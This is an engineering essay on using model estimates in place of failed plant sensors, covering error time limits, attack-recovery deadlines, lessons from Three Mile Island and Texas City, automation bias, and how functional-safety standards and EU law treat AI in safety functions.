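Engineers can also use replayed outages to find how long an estimate stays usable. They set a tolerance, which is the largest error the application can accept, and record how long the error stayed within that tolerance in each of the 99 replays. They then take the 10th shortest time. In the next outage, the error has a 90% chance of staying within tolerance for at least that long, again if that outage is like the others.

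If engineers know the largest possible error in the model's inputs, they can calculate a limit without replays. In the water tank, a flow error of at most 1 cubic metre an hour makes the calculated level drift by up to 0.1 metre an hour, so a tolerance of 0.3 metre allows 3 hours. In general, for a tank like this,

time limit = (tolerance − starting error) / fastest growth of the error.

If the last good reading could have been wrong by 0.05 metre, the limit is 2.5 hours. The limit runs from the last reading that engineers trust, not from the alarm, so if the sensor was stuck for an hour before anyone noticed, only 1.5 hours remain. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls the equivalent limit, counted from the start of an attack on the sensors, the maximum tolerable anomaly duration. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time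 Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) similarly widens the bound between readings, based on the fastest rate at which the process can change.

In an unstable process, a larger error tolerance adds little to the time that predictions can be used. For the runaway reaction with a = 1.1 and an unmodelled drift of 0.5 °C an hour, the prediction error stays within 5 °C for 7 hours and within 10 °C for only 11. In the heated tank, the same drift never causes an error above 5 °C, so a tolerance of 5 °C needs no time limit.

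All these limits depend on the worst-case figure. The water tank's figure of 1 cubic metre an hour might come from the flow meter's calibration certificate, which does not cover leaks. If a leak of 2 cubic metres an hour adds to the meter's error, the limit falls from 3 hours to 1.

### Deadlines from reachable states

A fixed tolerance does not account for how close the plant is to an unsafe state when the sensor fails. Research on attacks that feed false sensor readings to a controller addresses this by calculating every state the plant could have reached. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the last state recorded before the attack. It steps a linear model of the plant forward using the recorded control actions, and at each step it widens the set of possible states by the model's largest one-step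 error, ε. The deadline is the last step before the set touches an unsafe state.

In the water tank, the true level after h hours could be up to 0.1h metres above or below the calculated one. If the tank is at its target with 1 metre of spare height, the range of possible levels reaches the rim at 10 hours, so with hourly steps the deadline is 9 hours. If the level is already 0.6 metres above target and the controller holds it there, the deadline is 3 hours, even though the model's error is the same.

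One of their tests simulates a vehicle that turns by driving its wheels at different speeds, with a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds. The attack began at 4 seconds, and they assumed that the system detected it at 5.6 seconds. By then, the deadline was 3 to 5 control steps away, or at most 0.1 seconds, depending on the type of attack. The whole recovery calculation took less than a millisecond. In all fifteen simulated cases, across five systems, the recovery method brought the system back to a target state in time.

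The guarantee holds only if the real plant never differs from the linear model by more than ε in a step. For the simulated vehicle, which follows a linear equation, ε was below 10⁻⁷. A learned model of a wastewater plant would have a far larger ε and much shorter deadlines, and nobody could establish its ε with certainty from past data.

The calculation also needs the control actions after detection, which are not yet known. Zhang and colleagues calculate one deadline with zero action and another with the current action, then use the later one. This suits their purpose, because they want a time before which a special recovery controller could still keep the system safe. Operators who intend to keep the normal controller running on the estimate would have to calculate the deadline from that controller's actions.

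*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found only 30 relevant papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than on detecting attacks. Some later work combines recovery with detection. *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xu, Chen and colleagues) describes a method that calculates for how many future steps recovery would still be possible, and adjusts the alarm threshold to keep that number at a chosen minimum. The threshold is high when there is time to spare, which makes false alarms rare, and lower when time is short, so that a smaller disagreement between prediction and reading sets off the alarm.

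The range of possible states in their method grows until a slower calculation resets it, much as a manual reading resets the water tank's error. That calculation searches for the smallest number of faulty sensors that would explain the recorded data, so it needs enough healthy sensors to identify the faulty ones. A plant with a single level sensor has no spare sensor for this.

For a chemical plant, the calculation need not be slow. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* does most of the calculation in advance, producing formulas that depend on the estimated state, and substitutes the current estimate while the plant runs. It tests this method on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant also used in the sensor-fault benchmark.

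These deadlines all assume that disturbances have a known maximum. According to a talk summary from Chalmers, a Swedish university, random disturbances may have no upper limit, which can invalidate the guarantees. The set of possible states is then unbounded, and a strict calculation would leave no safe time. In *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Burbano and colleagues instead look for the control actions most likely to bring the system back to a target state within a given time. Engineers then have to decide whether the probability of recovering in time is high enough.

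## Acting on predicted rather than observed states

Time limits and error bounds help only if whoever uses a value knows that it is an estimate. On a control-room screen, an estimated level of 2 metres can look the same as a measured one. If an operator or a controller moves a valve based on the estimate, any error in it affects the plant itself. Two accidents with detailed official reports show how this can happen, although neither involved AI. In both, operators relied on ordinary instruments that gave misleading readings.

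### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, which severely damaged its core. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a relief valve opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had, and water escaped for more than two hours. The Commission notes that the plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

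The operators made a second, more damaging inference when they judged from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, that the circuit was full. A high level normally means this, but with a valve stuck open at the top of the tank, the level could stay high while the circuit lost water. The emergency cooling pumps had started automatically, and to avoid overfilling, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

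In both cases, as with a soft sensor, one quantity stood in for another because the two normally agree. A model that takes the commanded valve position as an input will be wrong when the valve sticks, as the light was, so engineers should use the measured position or the flow through the valve where they can.

The accident is weaker evidence about how well a good model would have done. The light had a single input, while a model could also have used the falling pressure. But the operators did not heed other indications that the valve was open, so one more correct value on the panel might not have helped. The Commission also blamed poor training and the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and some key indicators were on the back of the panel.

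### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower's level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span within the bottom 2.7 metres. The table compares the transmitter's readings with the levels that investigators calculated afterwards.

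| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this indicated | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled. The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged part. Once liquid covers that part completely, a higher level does not increase the push, but heating reduces it by making the liquid less dense. The Board traced the false reading to a calibration that did not match the liquid's density at operating temperature.

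The operator at the control board believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. He probably learned to expect this from earlier startups. In 15 of the unit's 19 startups since April 2000, including this one, the level had risen beyond the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Nobody had investigated the earlier cases. BP had a program for recording when a unit left its operating envelope, but it had no upper limit for this tower's level, and nobody had switched on its automatic reports to managers.

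A soft sensor trained on this plant's historian would have learned the transmitter's false pattern. It would also have scored well on held-out data, because those levels came from the same transmitter. Using a transmitter outside its valid range for a long time without an accident does not make its readings valid.

The operator could have detected the overfilling from other instruments. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also false, and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the difference between the two figures implied that about 105 cubic metres of liquid were accumulating every hour. But the inflow and outflow were on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. After a similar accident at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, the UK's Health and Safety Executive had recommended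 displays that include this balance where appropriate.

A calculation from the flows would have been a better guide than the level instrument, so this part of the accident supports using models. Much of the rest concerns management and maintenance. Supervisors knew the transmitter needed repair but postponed the work until after the startup. A separate high-level alarm failed, the gauge glass on the tower was too dirty to read, and the operator was on his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts. The plant would also have had to maintain any learned model installed there.

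Accident reports are unlikely to settle how dangerous learned estimates are, because companies publish so little about using them.

### How people rely on automated advice

Several recent control-room experiments used the same simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth also had an AI system that recommended actions. Each person faced three faults: a failure of the automatic pressure control in a methanol tank, a failure of the tank's main nitrogen supply, and a cooling fault that came with a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor.

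*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measured the effort this took in 41 people, 21 with the AI system and 20 without. During the critical alarms, people with AI support had pupils about 8% smaller (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort. Their pulse was also 7 to 9 beats a minute lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

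Less effort is good if the advice is right, but an operator who had stopped checking the advice would also show less effort. Pupil size therefore cannot distinguish a well-supported operator from an inattentive one. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), on an AI system in the same line of research, found better performance and lower workload but warned that people may become less aware of the plant's state as they come to depend on the system. The groups and faults in the formaldehyde experiments varied in how much help people received, but none included wrong advice, which is the case that matters most for a silent failure.

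*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated process with an aid that was right for several trials. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced accuracy much more. This suggests that a blank display is safer than a plausible wrong number, because a person who sees a blank has to look elsewhere.

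The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions apparently led the radiologists to rely on the later ones.

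A slow decline in an AI system's reliability is also hard to notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI system that became less reliable over four rounds. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly. Making their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's did not help physicians notice. Eight of the 24 who did so noticed the decline when asked, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first.

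Explaining AI predictions to operators may not help much. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that explanations had very little influence on nurses in a test of AI predictions. The algorithm's recommendation, shown as a solid red bar, influenced them more than everything else on the screen. An error bound in small type beside a large predicted value could have just as little effect.

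Operators can watch how the plant responds, so they may discover a mistake sooner than clinicians who judge separate cases. However, operators at Three Mile Island and Texas City had hours to discover their mistakes and did not catch them in time to prevent the accidents.

### Why optimisers select for error

Many plants use software that compares possible settings and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Choosing settings this way makes errors worse even when the model is right on average.

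Suppose an optimiser looks for the coolest of 20 reactor settings, all of which would in fact give 80 °C. A model predicts the temperature for each setting, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The optimiser picks the setting with the lowest prediction, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true temperature, or about 76.3 °C. The reactor then runs at 80 °C, about 3.7 °C hotter than predicted, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

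The gap averages 2.3 °C with five settings and 5.0 °C with 100, so searching more settings gives a more misleading prediction. If the errors partly share a cause, such as one faulty pressure gauge, the gap shrinks, but the shared error shifts all the predictions in the same direction.

The same effect applies to safety limits. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and all 20 settings would actually give 82 °C. Each prediction has a 16% chance of falling below the limit, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 97%. An optimiser that may choose any setting predicted to be safe would therefore almost always choose an unsafe one.

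Optimisers also tend to choose settings where the model's predictions are least accurate. Suppose a plant has 20 settings, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C for the ten it has used often and 4 °C for the ten it has never used. If all 20 would give the same temperature, an optimiser seeking the lowest predicted temperature picks an unused setting about 98% of the time, and the reactor runs about 6 °C hotter than predicted on average. Tests on historical data would mostly measure the 1 °C errors. This may partly explain why, in the fusion study by Shi and colleagues, the network with the lowest forecast error did not produce the best controller.

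With a working thermometer, the operators would see the extra 3.7 °C soon after the change and could reverse it. If the model has replaced the thermometer, the display still shows 76.3 °C.

Engineers can correct part of the error in advance. If the prediction errors and the settings' true temperatures both vary by 2 °C, half of the apparent advantage of the best-looking setting is error on average, and moving every prediction halfway towards the average corrects for this. The correction works only if engineers know how large the errors are at those settings. For settings the plant has never used, a larger safety margin or a short supervised trial with a real thermometer is safer.

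### A language model checked by a forecast

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tested *Neuro-Agentic Control*, a design in which a language model proposes the actions. They used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research, and aimed to keep a tank's level below 1,000 mm.

TimesFM, a forecasting foundation model, reads the last 720 values of the level and predicts the next 24. If the predicted peak is above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the forecast, the recent trend and extracts from the plant manual, and proposes three ways to drain the tank. Each proposal has a drain rate μ, a negative number in millimetres per step, and a duration δ in steps. The software rejects proposals that would add water, drain faster than 60 mm a step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps. It then adjusts the forecast for each remaining proposal:

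adjusted level(t) = forecast level(t) + μ · min(t + 1, δ).

It chooses the proposal with the lowest adjusted peak, or does nothing if none improves on the original forecast. The cycle takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, fast enough for many tanks.

In the second step, which Gopali and colleagues present as a physics-based check on the language model, the formula only adds a straight line to the forecast. Any drain lowers every point of the forecast, including its peak, and so passes, while any proposal to add water raises every point and fails. A one-line rule that allowed only drains would therefore accept and reject the same actions without using the forecast. The forecast matters only for deciding when to act and for ranking the drains.

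They ran 15 trials on recorded data with artificial disturbances added, then repeated them with two other forecasting models, an LSTM and a TCN (a convolutional network). They report that their system prevented five breaches, compared with four for the LSTM and two for the TCN. The table also lists how many breaches each model predicted.

| Forecasting model | Trials with a predicted peak above 1,000 mm | Trials in which the adjusted peak was below 1,000 mm |
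|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

A model can "prevent" a breach only if it has predicted one, so this score rewards models that predict more breaches. The LSTM version "prevented" every breach it predicted, but this means only that the forecast minus the proposed drain was below 1,000 mm. The test had no simulated or real tank for the drains to act on, so nobody knows which of the predicted breaches would have happened. The written results also report prevented breaches in four of the five sudden-spike trials, while the trial table lists three.

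The check would miss several kinds of wrong action. The most important is a correct response to a false reading. In three of the eight trials where the system chose to drain the tank, the disturbance was one that Gopali and colleagues describe as either a slow sensor bias or random corruption of the sensor. In a real plant, the tank's level might have been normal, and the system would have drained it because of a faulty sensor.

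The check also has no lower limit on the level. Draining 40 mm per step would remove 960 mm over the 24-step forecast and nearly empty a tank at 1,000 mm, yet the software would rank this drain above slower ones. The data contain 14,996 readings from about four hours, or roughly one per second, so the drain would take about 24 seconds, which seems far faster than such a tank could drain. The manual also forbids opening one particular valve during a high-level alarm without permission, but the software cannot enforce this rule because a proposal has no field for the valve.

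Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line formula leaves out inflow, sensor delays and other effects, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator. The simulator would remove impossible drains but would still start from the same level reading. To detect a false reading, the system would need a second source, such as the balance of measured inflow and outflow. To detect a stuck valve, it would have to compare the level after each action with the predicted level and stop if they differed. A stronger language model would probably propose better drains but would not add either check.

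### Marking estimates on screens and in the historian

The valve light at Three Mile Island would have been less misleading with the label "signal to close sent". An estimate likewise needs to be labeled as an estimate, ideally with the time since the last real reading and the time left before the plant must stop using it. The experiments on wrong advice suggest also removing the number when the time limit is reached, so that operators see a gap.

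Software that uses a value needs to know whether it was measured or predicted. OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, attaches a status code to each value that marks it as good, uncertain or bad, and one of the uncertain codes is for substituted values. For stored data, the standard can also mark a value as raw, calculated or interpolated. These marks help only if every later program reads them, and they are lost if someone exports only the times and values to a spreadsheet. It is safer to store the estimate under its own name and leave the sensor's record empty where readings are missing.

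Estimates that are not labeled as such can also end up as training data for the next model. Where real readings are plentiful, they dilute the old model's mistakes. But if the sensor always fails during a certain kind of process upset, the record for those periods contains only the model's output, and each retraining will repeat the model's mistakes.

Tests also understate a model's error when the test data include its own earlier estimates. Suppose the model's average error is 2 °C and 40% of the test values are its own estimates. Its error on those will be close to zero, so the test will give an average error of about 1.2 °C.

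### Limits on what an estimate can change

Engineers can also restrict how far and how fast a controller may act on an estimate. In the heated tank described earlier, each extra point of valve opening eventually raises the temperature by 5 °C. If the controller may move the valve by no more than one point from its position when the thermometer failed, the valve movement caused by a wrong estimate can shift the temperature by at most 5 °C. The limit can also prevent a needed correction when the estimate is right. If colder water flows in and the tank needs three more points of steam, the controller can supply only one, and the tank settles 10 °C too cold.

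Limiting how fast the controller can move the valve gives people time to take a manual reading before a mistake becomes large. It also helps when the sensor comes back, because without a limit the controller may move the valve sharply if, for example, the thermometer's reading is 4 °C away from the estimate.

Slow action can be dangerous in an unstable process, such as a runaway reaction that needs cooling quickly. One solution is to allow fast moves in the safe direction and only slow ones in the other. Engineers have to decide in advance which direction is safe, and this is not always obvious during an emergency. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced the cooling because they thought too much water was the danger. A plant could therefore also list actions that no estimate may justify, with cutting emergency cooling near the top.

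### Fallbacks and their costs

When an estimate reaches its time limit or its inputs leave the operating envelope, the plant needs a fallback.

The simplest fallback is to hold the valve or pump at its current setting. Repeating the last reading to the controller can be much worse, because the controller may keep adding steam, as it does when a thermometer sticks. Holding the valve works well for a while in the heated tank, which tends to correct itself. In the pumped tank, which has a floor area of 10 square metres, a rise in inflow from 50 to 55 cubic metres an hour would use up 1 metre of spare height in two hours if the pump were held steady. In a runaway reaction, holding the cooling steady may be worse than using a poor estimate.

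Reducing the load slows the process. If the pumped tank runs at half its usual flow, a 2% meter error fills it half as fast, so it overflows after 20 hours instead of 10. But the plant loses production, and the new load may be outside the conditions in which the engineers tested the model.

Manual control lets operators use information that the model does not, such as a gauge on the equipment, a laboratory sample or what a worker sees on site. But it takes their time and attention. BP had estimated that running three units at Texas City took the board operator about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions, and one study that the Board cites found that workload more than doubled during upsets. Amazu and colleagues write that operators who have spent long periods only monitoring an automated plant may not be ready to take over when it fails. A plant that relies on manual control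 therefore needs enough staff for the worst hour, and those staff need regular practice.

Shutting down is often the safest choice, but it also carries risk because the plant has to start again. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites industry guidance that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. If that is a rate per hour, a 12-hour startup carries as much risk as 60 hours of normal operation, which is 48 hours more than if the plant had kept running.

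Suppose that running on an estimate makes an accident m times as likely per hour as usual, and that the repair takes T hours. Ignoring the risk of the shutdown itself, stopping is then safer when

m · T > 48.

For an 8-hour repair, stopping is safer only if running on the estimate makes an accident more than six times as likely. For a 24-hour repair, stopping is safer if the estimate doubles the risk. Engineers will rarely know this multiplier, m, and a plant that handles explosive materials may have a much larger startup risk than a waterworks. Still, the calculation shows why running on a good estimate can be justified during a short outage but not a long one.

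A restart is also a poor time to depend on a soft sensor, because the plant passes through conditions that are rare in its records. At Texas City, most startups had taken the liquid level beyond the transmitter's range. If the physical sensor is still broken, the engineers should repair it before starting up. BP's supervisors had put off repairs at Texas City to save time.

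## Safety standards, rules and the assurance case

Where a wrong reading could hurt people, engineers have to justify using an estimate instead of a sensor reading. The methods for doing so come from functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on sensors, logic and actuators working when needed. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *AI at work* (2021) describes the standards for particular industries that derive from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants. These standards are not laws in themselves, but regulators and insurers generally use them to judge good practice.

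### From a hazard to a failure probability

Suppose the pumped tank from the earlier examples holds a corrosive liquid instead of water, and an overflow could injure someone on the floor below. Without other protection, failures of the ordinary level control would cause an overflow about once in ten years. Engineers could not assume a much lower rate, because IEC 61511 does not allow them to claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for ordinary control.

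The company decides that it can accept one overflow in 2,000 years, so it adds a safety function. A separate level switch closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. The switch, its logic and the valve together may fail on at most this share of the occasions when the tank needs them:

0.0005 overflows a year / 0.1 overflows a year = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often or all the time, the level depends on dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns of the table use the rule of three to give the failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence of meeting the upper limit of each level.

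| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 | 34,000 years |

The tank needs SIL 2. Nobody waits for 299 demands to prove that a level switch is good enough, because engineers can calculate the figure from failure rates. If a switch develops λ hidden dangerous faults a year and technicians test it every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so

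probability of failure when needed ≈ λT/2.

A switch that develops a hidden fault once in 400 years on average, and is tested yearly, has a probability of 0.00125 of not working when needed. That uses up a quarter of the tank's allowance and leaves the rest for the logic and the valve.

The calculation also assumes that the safety function and ordinary control fail independently, which is why the standards require them to be separate. For industrial furnaces, the ISO 13577 series requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of the process control system, according to the text in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh. The two systems may exchange information only if doing so cannot compromise the protection.

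Suppose a soft sensor replaced the tank's level switch and took its inputs from the control loop's own instruments. If one in ten of the events that could overflow the tank began with a fault that also made the soft sensor miss the high level, the safety function would fail in at least one in ten of those events. That is too often even for SIL 1, however accurate the soft sensor is the rest of the time.

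### Why a learned model does not fit the calculation

Functional safety distinguishes random failures, such as a worn-out component, from systematic ones, which come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same circumstances do. The formula λT/2 covers only random failures. A trained network's errors are systematic, because it does not wear out and gives the same wrong level whenever the same conditions recur. A second copy on another computer would make the same mistake at the same moment.

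The yearly test used for sensors does not work for a model's estimates either. A technician can check a level switch by raising the liquid or lifting the float, but can check a model's upset estimates only during an upset.

IEC's draft of the next edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures. A company may still claim that it has met its target if it has followed all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such failures. This approach suits conventional software, because a reviewer can trace each piece of code to a written requirement.

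A learned model has much less to trace. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) explains that the training data replace the specification, so there are no individual requirements to check. Engineers usually design protective measures so that they can test each one separately, but adding training examples to improve a network's estimates during a pump failure might unintentionally change its estimates during a feed change. The report also warns that good accuracy is generally not enough to establish safety, and that "what is not in the data cannot be learned".

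The remaining option is testing, and the table shows how much is needed. The tank threatens to overflow about once in ten years, so 299 real demands would take nearly 3,000 years. Testing with replayed outages is quicker, but few plants have recorded hundreds of independent upsets. Showing that the tank meets its actual target of 0.005 would take 598 upsets without a failure, and showing SIL 3 would take thousands.

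The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists one use of AI in safety software, fault correction, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above. In *Simulation-Enhanced Soft Sensors for Industrial-Grade Virtual Sensing*, Strauch and Bierweiler (2025) of Siemens promote virtual sensors for supplying values while a measuring system is broken, but they name safety applications among the cases where conventional measurement remains the reference.

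### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by how directly it is involved in the safety function. The table lists the usage levels, with an example of each for a tank whose fill level is estimated.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | The estimate triggers or withholds the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model checks whether the level switch has drifted |
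| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps engineers choose the shutdown limit |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The estimate drives the ordinary control loop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The estimate fills a gap in the historian |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to reach the same assurance, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. At level D, a plant can apply existing safety concepts to any class. At every other level, class II needs additional requirements, and class III has no accepted route. Models that keep learning during operation are acceptable only at level D.

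The tank level calculated by adding up inflow minus outflow would probably be class I, because an engineer can read and check every number in the calculation. The report places deep networks in class II or III. If both could do the job, the calculation would be much easier to justify, even if the network had a slightly lower average error.

Level C is easy to overlook because the model never touches the safety system. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs the safety system. Suppose the threat of an overflow is ten times as likely per hour when the tank runs on the estimate as when it runs on the level transmitter. If the tank ran on the estimate all year, the level switch would have to stop an overflow once a year instead of once in ten years. The same switch would then let through one overflow every 200 years, ten times the accepted rate.

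Limiting the hours the tank runs on the estimate solves most of this problem. If it does so for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, threatened overflows average 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109 a year, which leads to one actual overflow in about 1,830 years. To get back to one in 2,000 years, the safety function needs a failure probability of 0.0046 instead of 0.005.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed compartment, one set of networks estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings. A second model forecasts how the gas will spread and gives error bounds. Operators can use the forecast to act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen in air. At that limit, conventional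 logic without AI automatically triggers an emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues therefore classify their system as level D.

The shutdown is separate from the models, but the classification is doubtful. The forecast is meant to let operators prevent shutdowns, so it changes how often the ship needs the shutdown system, which is the report's own example of level C. A class II model would have to meet the additional requirements at level C but not at level D. The forecast also uses the same hydrogen sensors as the shutdown. If a sensor reads too low, the shutdown may come late, and the forecast will falsely reassure operators who might otherwise have stepped in. The models have also not yet been tested in a ship's compartment. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested them on releases in an open-ended rectangular channel because they knew of no open data from a ship.

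TR 5469 suggests making a system safer by adding a conventional backup to the model, limiting the model's output with a non-AI supervisor, or combining several models through a voter. It warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when there are many inputs, and that tight limits on the output can leave a system that merely copies the limiter. A human supervisor can also add risk. In the report's example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

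The car industry has gone further with a similar problem. Cars have no direct sensor for a battery's state of charge, so they estimate it from other readings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such an estimate. This specification covers AI in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262, the general car safety standard. Engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system, and if these are hard to meet, they revise the design of the system around it. Process plants do not yet have an equivalent specification.

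### Where the standards stand in late 2026

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it has no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from DIN, the German standards body, engineers are meant to use Part 1 together with the existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

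The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one. IEC (2026) lists the standard as in development, although the vote on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 and the final draft of Part 3, on software, entered its approval stage in June. The 61508 Association, a UK industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The process-industry series, IEC 61511, is further along, as IEC issued a full set in June 2026.

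The 2025 draft of the third edition extends the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440, but not to class III. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, its route for class II models will depend on an unpublished document. An operator who wants to use a neural network inside a safety function in 2027 may therefore have no complete standard to follow.

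### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main government advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Following it is voluntary.

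The guidance covers many of the risks of replacing a sensor reading with a prediction. It warns that models drift when production changes, and that operators who rely on AI may miss what the AI misses and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. It recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as vibration, temperature and voltage sensors or their own senses. It also advises owners to decide in advance when the plant should stop using the AI, and to have a failsafe that returns the plant to conventional automation or manual control.

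When AI is used for control, CISA advises owners to limit how far it may act on equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. This warning seems to apply to the system that Gopali and colleagues tested, in which a language model proposed how to drain a tank before it reached its limit. Soft sensors can also produce plausible but false values, so operators should not read the warning as an endorsement of other models.

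The guidance is too general. It recommends alternative sensors but doesn't require them to be independent of the model's inputs, and a steam-pressure gauge that already feeds the soft sensor would be a poor check on it. The guidance also sets no accuracy figures or time limits. Its worked example is about predictive maintenance, where the risk it names is replacing equipment too early. CISA notes that current AI standards mostly address ordinary IT systems. NSA (2025), a summary from one of the partner agencies, sensibly advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, but engineers still need a method for weighing them.

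### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It is unclear whether this covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze, because its behaviour came from training but no longer changes in the plant.

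The AI Act can classify an AI system that replaces a sensor reading as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that already needs an independent assessment under product law. The second applies if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One of the Act's examples is a system for monitoring water pressure.

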